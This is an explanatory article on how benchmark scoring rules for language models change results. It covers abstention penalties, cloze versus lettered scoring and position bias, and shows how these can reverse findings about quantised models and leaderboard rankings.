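Plain accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper led by OpenAI researchers, argues that this kind of scoring encourages developers to build models that state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* points out that a test that checks only the final answer can also reward lucky guesses and flawed reasoning.

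Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *w*, and abstaining earns *c*. A model with a chance *p* of being right gains by answering only if

$$p > \frac{w + c}{1 + w}$$

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. On the other 40, one model guesses and gets ten right on average, while the other abstains.

| Marking | Worth answering above | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
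|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| Lose 1/3 for a wrong answer | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| Lose 1 for a wrong answer | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| Lose 3 for a wrong answer | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| Half a point for abstaining, no penalty | 50% | 70 | 80 |

With the usual loss of 1/3 point for a wrong answer, a model that can rule out one of four options gains on average by guessing among the other three. The 2025 paper proposes choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

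The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do in practice, and changing the penalty can change which model ranks first. Testers also need to separate abstention from refusal. Llama 2 7B's refusals on moral scenarios came from its safety training and don't show that it abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

With stored option probabilities, a tester can apply a threshold without asking the model to abstain. On the plant question, the model's top option, oxygen, has a share of 0.544, so a 75% threshold would count the question as unanswered and the model would not lose 3 points. The resulting score measures how useful the probabilities are for deciding when to trust an answer, but the same model might still tell a user that plants take in oxygen.

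## Can the choice of score reverse a finding?

The choice of score can reverse a finding, at least in small models. The clearest evidence comes from research on quantisation, which stores a model's weights (its learned parameters) at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory. Researchers judge the damage by comparing benchmark scores before and after quantisation. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) makes this comparison for eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, scoring the same questions under several rules.

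One of their tests was HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one. The table shows how the accuracy of SmolLM2 1.7B on the same 2,000 questions changed when the model was reduced from 16 to 4 bits.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, average per token | +9.8 | yes |
| Cloze, raw sum | +0.8 | no |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 | yes |
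| Lettered, averaged over both orders | −7.3 | yes |

A researcher using the first rule would report that quantisation made the model better at rejecting invented answers, while one using the third would report serious damage.

The two cloze rules differ only in whether they divide by the answer's length in tokens, so they always agree when both answers are the same length. The nine-point gap between them must therefore come from questions whose answers differ in length.

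### Errors that change with the treatment

Every scoring rule makes some mistakes, but most of them can't reverse a before-and-after comparison. Abbas and colleagues show why with a simple model of measurement. Suppose a program marks written answers. It accepts a share *s* of the correct ones and rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is π, the measured accuracy is

$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

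If *s* and *c* stay the same after quantisation, the measured change is the true change multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1. For any marker that does better than chance, this factor is positive and at most 1, so constant error rates can shrink a change but can't create or reverse one.

For example, suppose the scoring program accepts 80% of correct answers (*s* = 0.80) and rejects 95% of wrong ones (*c* = 0.95), and quantisation lowers true accuracy from 60% to 50%. Measured accuracy falls from 50% to 42.5%, which understates the drop but gets its direction right. Now suppose the quantised model also writes tidier replies, so the program accepts 98% of its correct answers. Measured accuracy then rises from 50% to 51.5%, even though true accuracy fell by ten points.

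A preference for one position in the list can cause the same problem in lettered scoring. HaluEval's original order always puts the correct answer first. SmolLM2 135M scores 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in reverse, so its score measures almost nothing except its preference for the first position. Quantizing the models to 4 bits significantly changed how often each of the eight chose the first option. The rate rose in five models and fell in three, by up to 11 points. On ARC-Easy alone, it rose by 59.5 points for SmolLM2 360M.

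### Do cloze and lettered scoring measure the same effect?

Abbas and colleagues compared the scores of 8-bit and 4-bit quantised versions of eight models with those of the 16-bit versions on four sets of questions. Across the resulting 64 score changes, the changes measured by cloze scoring and those measured by lettered scoring had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

Noise alone would keep that correlation below 1, since many of the changes are close to zero. To find out how far below, the researchers repeatedly split the questions into random halves and checked how well each rule agreed with itself. The self-agreement was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. If both rules measured the same underlying changes, their correlation should be about

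$$\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.84} = 0.77$$

The observed correlation of 0.10 is far below this ceiling, whereas the two cloze rules from the table correlated at 0.60, just below their own ceiling of 0.62.

Position preference doesn't explain the whole gap. When the researchers rescored the questions in every rotation of the options, the correlation with cloze scoring rose only to 0.13, and the two methods still differed significantly in 14 of the 64 comparisons. It is unclear what else causes the difference. There is no independent record of the true change in accuracy, so the study can't establish which method is right.

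Real reversals are less common than the low correlation might suggest. Six changes were significant under both cloze and lettered scoring (in the original order), and three of them went in opposite directions under the two methods. Ten changes were significant under the per-token cloze rule. Only one of these was also significant under both of the other cloze rules, raw sums and PMI, but none reversed significantly under either rule.

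The study tested no model above two billion parameters, and larger ones may well show less disagreement. Three of the eight models score at chance on ARC-Easy in the lettered format, so their lettered results are mostly noise and position preference. That is a weaker explanation for the disagreement in SmolLM2 1.7B, the model in the table, which scores higher on ARC-Easy with letters than in cloze format.

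The same study found a reversal in confidence calibration. At 4 bits, SmolLM2 135M's expected calibration error on BoolQ rose by 0.154, the largest increase in the study. The model barely distinguished "yes" questions from "no" questions at either precision, but its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%. When the researchers removed that shift by adding a constant to the model's relative score for "yes", the calibration error fell by 0.031 instead of rising.

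The choice of score can also reverse a finding outside multiple choice. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), a study of how to mix data for instruction tuning, uses two measures of similarity to a reference answer to score written answers. With only one of these measures, seven of the study's eight main effects kept their direction and one reversed. Another effect shrank from 13.8 points to 4.8.

A finding can also survive a change of score simply because of the questions used. Abdallah and colleagues report that their popularity effect keeps its direction whether they score letters or full answers. But part of the effect comes from questions with only popular distractors, which would produce it under any score.

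### Five ways to get an answer

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024), compared a wider range of methods on questions about non-literal language. The questions covered seven phenomena, including irony, humour, metaphor and indirect requests, with 20 to 40 questions on each. The models, all old now, were GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, text-davinci-002, Llama 2 7B and FLAN-T5 XL. The methods were:

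- free writing, which the researchers marked by hand
- the probability of each option's text, with several corrections
- the probability of each option's label
- a rating of each option on a five-point scale, averaged using the model's probabilities for the five ratings
- the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question and of each option

No method was best for every model. Label scoring did best for three of the four, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, free writing did slightly better, and scoring the options' text also beat scoring their labels. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied by phenomenon. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, because there were so few questions on each phenomenon. At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is 9 percentage points. Ratings and similarity generally did worse, although the researchers favored ratings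 by reporting only the best of several scales for each model.

They also measured how well each method predicted the choices of human participants. They used a model's share of intended answers on each phenomenon to predict the human share, then calculated the log-likelihood of the human choices under that prediction. This score largely rose and fell with accuracy. A model that outperforms people predicts their choices poorly, so the two measures could have diverged, but no combination of model and method beat the human participants on all seven phenomena.

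The choice of method seemed to matter most for the weaker models. Tsvilodub and colleagues worry that even well-meaning researchers, with so many methods to choose from, will publish the one that gives the neatest result. They suggest registering the analysis in advance.

### Leaderboards and testing software

Two studies from 2024 show how scoring rules affect comparisons between models. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, scored four models with the same prompts under the rules of two testing frameworks. OpenCompass compares the probabilities of the option letters. The LM Evaluation Harness, as they ran it, scores the letter together with the option's full text, with or without length normalisation. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

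| Model | HellaSwag, raw sum | HellaSwag, per byte | OpenBookQA, letter | OpenBookQA, raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 83.8 | 61.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2 | 81.0 | 64.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.1 | 79.5 | 42.6 | 47.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.1 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 28.4 |

On HellaSwag, length normalisation adds 19 to 20 points to every model's score and does not change their ranking. On OpenBookQA, Mistral 7B beats Llama 2 70B by 3.4 points when only the answer letter is scored and loses by 11 points when the full answer text is scored, yet the paper states that Llama 2 70B came first throughout. With 500 questions, the 3.4-point lead could be due to chance, but the swing of nearly 15 points is harder to explain that way. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all four models score between 22.9% and 25.1% under the letter rule, but between 28.4% and 50.8% under raw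 sums. A reader who saw only the letter scores would conclude that the models were about equally bad at medicine.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 models on MMLU and then changed details of the test. Small changes to the prompt's wording hardly affected the ranking, but switching from lettered to cloze scoring reversed the order of 13 of the 55 pairs of models, a Kendall's tau of 0.53. (The paper defines its agreement measure as (τ + 1)/2, but the figure it reports for this comparison is plain tau.) Yi 6B fell from third place to eighth. It led Llama 2 13B by 9.0 points with lettered scoring but trailed it by 1.7 with cloze scoring.

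The researchers suspect that some models have learned the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check this without the training data. They recommend the hybrid format as a compromise. It reversed only eight pairs relative to the lettered ranking, but this agreement is an advantage only if the lettered ranking was right.

More recent models still change places when the scoring changes, often because their scores are close together. *Check The Scoreboard* ranked 31 models on 1,000 ARC questions. The ranking by plain accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from a reworded prompt, 0.86 with the ranking by Brier score on probabilities the models wrote out, and 0.80 with the ranking from a scheme in which models list the options they consider wrong. But the top 15 models were within 1.6 points of each other in plain accuracy. Rewording the prompt moved GPT-4.1 from 17th place to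 eighth, though its score rose by only half a point, about one standard error.

Some of the bigger changes in rank look like formatting failures. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the questions correctly but scored exactly 0 when it had to write out probabilities, probably because the software couldn't read its replies. Changes in rank under these schemes therefore reflect a mix of confidence, the ability to follow instructions and ordinary noise.

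### Three different problems

These examples show three kinds of disagreement between scores, which have different consequences. Let $b_i$ be the number of points that model *i* gains when the tester switches from one rule to another. The gap between two models then changes as follows:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + (b_i - b_j)$$

| What changes | Example | Old gap | $b_i - b_j$ | New gap |
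|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, by a similar amount | Mistral 7B against Llama 2 13B on HellaSwag, raw sum to per byte | +1.1 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| The order of two models | Yi 6B against Llama 2 13B on MMLU, lettered to cloze | +9.0 | −10.7 | −1.7 |
| The sign of an effect | SmolLM2 1.7B at 4 bits against 16 bits on HaluEval, cloze per token to lettered | +9.8 | −23.4 | −13.6 |

A similar shift for every model is harmless within one report and misleads only across reports, as with acc and acc_norm.

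When changing the scoring rule changes the order of the models, a claim that one model is better holds only for a specified rule. Qian and colleagues, for example, found that their ranking of training corpora reversed between two setups, although the setups differed in more than the score.

A sign change follows from the same arithmetic applied to two versions of one model, but it requires the change of scoring rule to affect the two versions differently. Yi 6B loses 18.7 points on MMLU when scoring moves from letters to cloze. If a quantised Yi 6B also lost 18.7 points, the measured effect of quantisation would be the same under both rules. A leaderboard's stability therefore doesn't settle whether before-and-after comparisons are reliable.

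### What a report needs to state

Readers can't tell from a single score per model which of the three problems they face. The report needs to give every model's score under at least two rules, on the same questions, so that readers can calculate the shifts. It should also specify each rule in full: the prompt format, any correction for length or wording, the order of the options and the treatment of unreadable replies.

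To judge the effect of a change such as quantisation, readers need each rule's scores before and after the change, with an error margin for the difference. They also need a direct test of whether the rules disagree, because an effect that is significant under one rule but not another may be nearly the same size under both. Abbas and colleagues ran such a test question by question and found that the per-token and raw-sum cloze rules differed significantly in only six of the 64 comparisons, all on HaluEval.

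Counting changed answers also helps, because accuracy shows only the net change. In the first round of tests, 4-bit quantisation raised Gemma 3 1B's HaluEval accuracy by only 0.6 points, but 7.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. For scores based on answer letters, the report should also include how often the model picks the first option before and after the treatment.

Some differences that look like effects of the score come from the software. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, found that library versions and the way a model was run changed LM Evaluation Harness results, sometimes by less than one or two per cent and sometimes by more. With the 8-bit method that Abbas and colleagues tested, regrouping the questions into different batches changed up to 6.4% of answers. In two of six models, regrouping changed more answers than the 8-bit quantisation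 did. Reports should therefore give software versions, and evaluations should use the same batches at every precision.

Publishing the raw option scores and the model's replies lets others try new scoring rules and reveals obvious mistakes. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official results from HELM, Stanford University's testing framework, with local reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the official and local runs used different questions even though they shared the same recipe. On another, the official replies from Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the local replies contained text and scored a few points.
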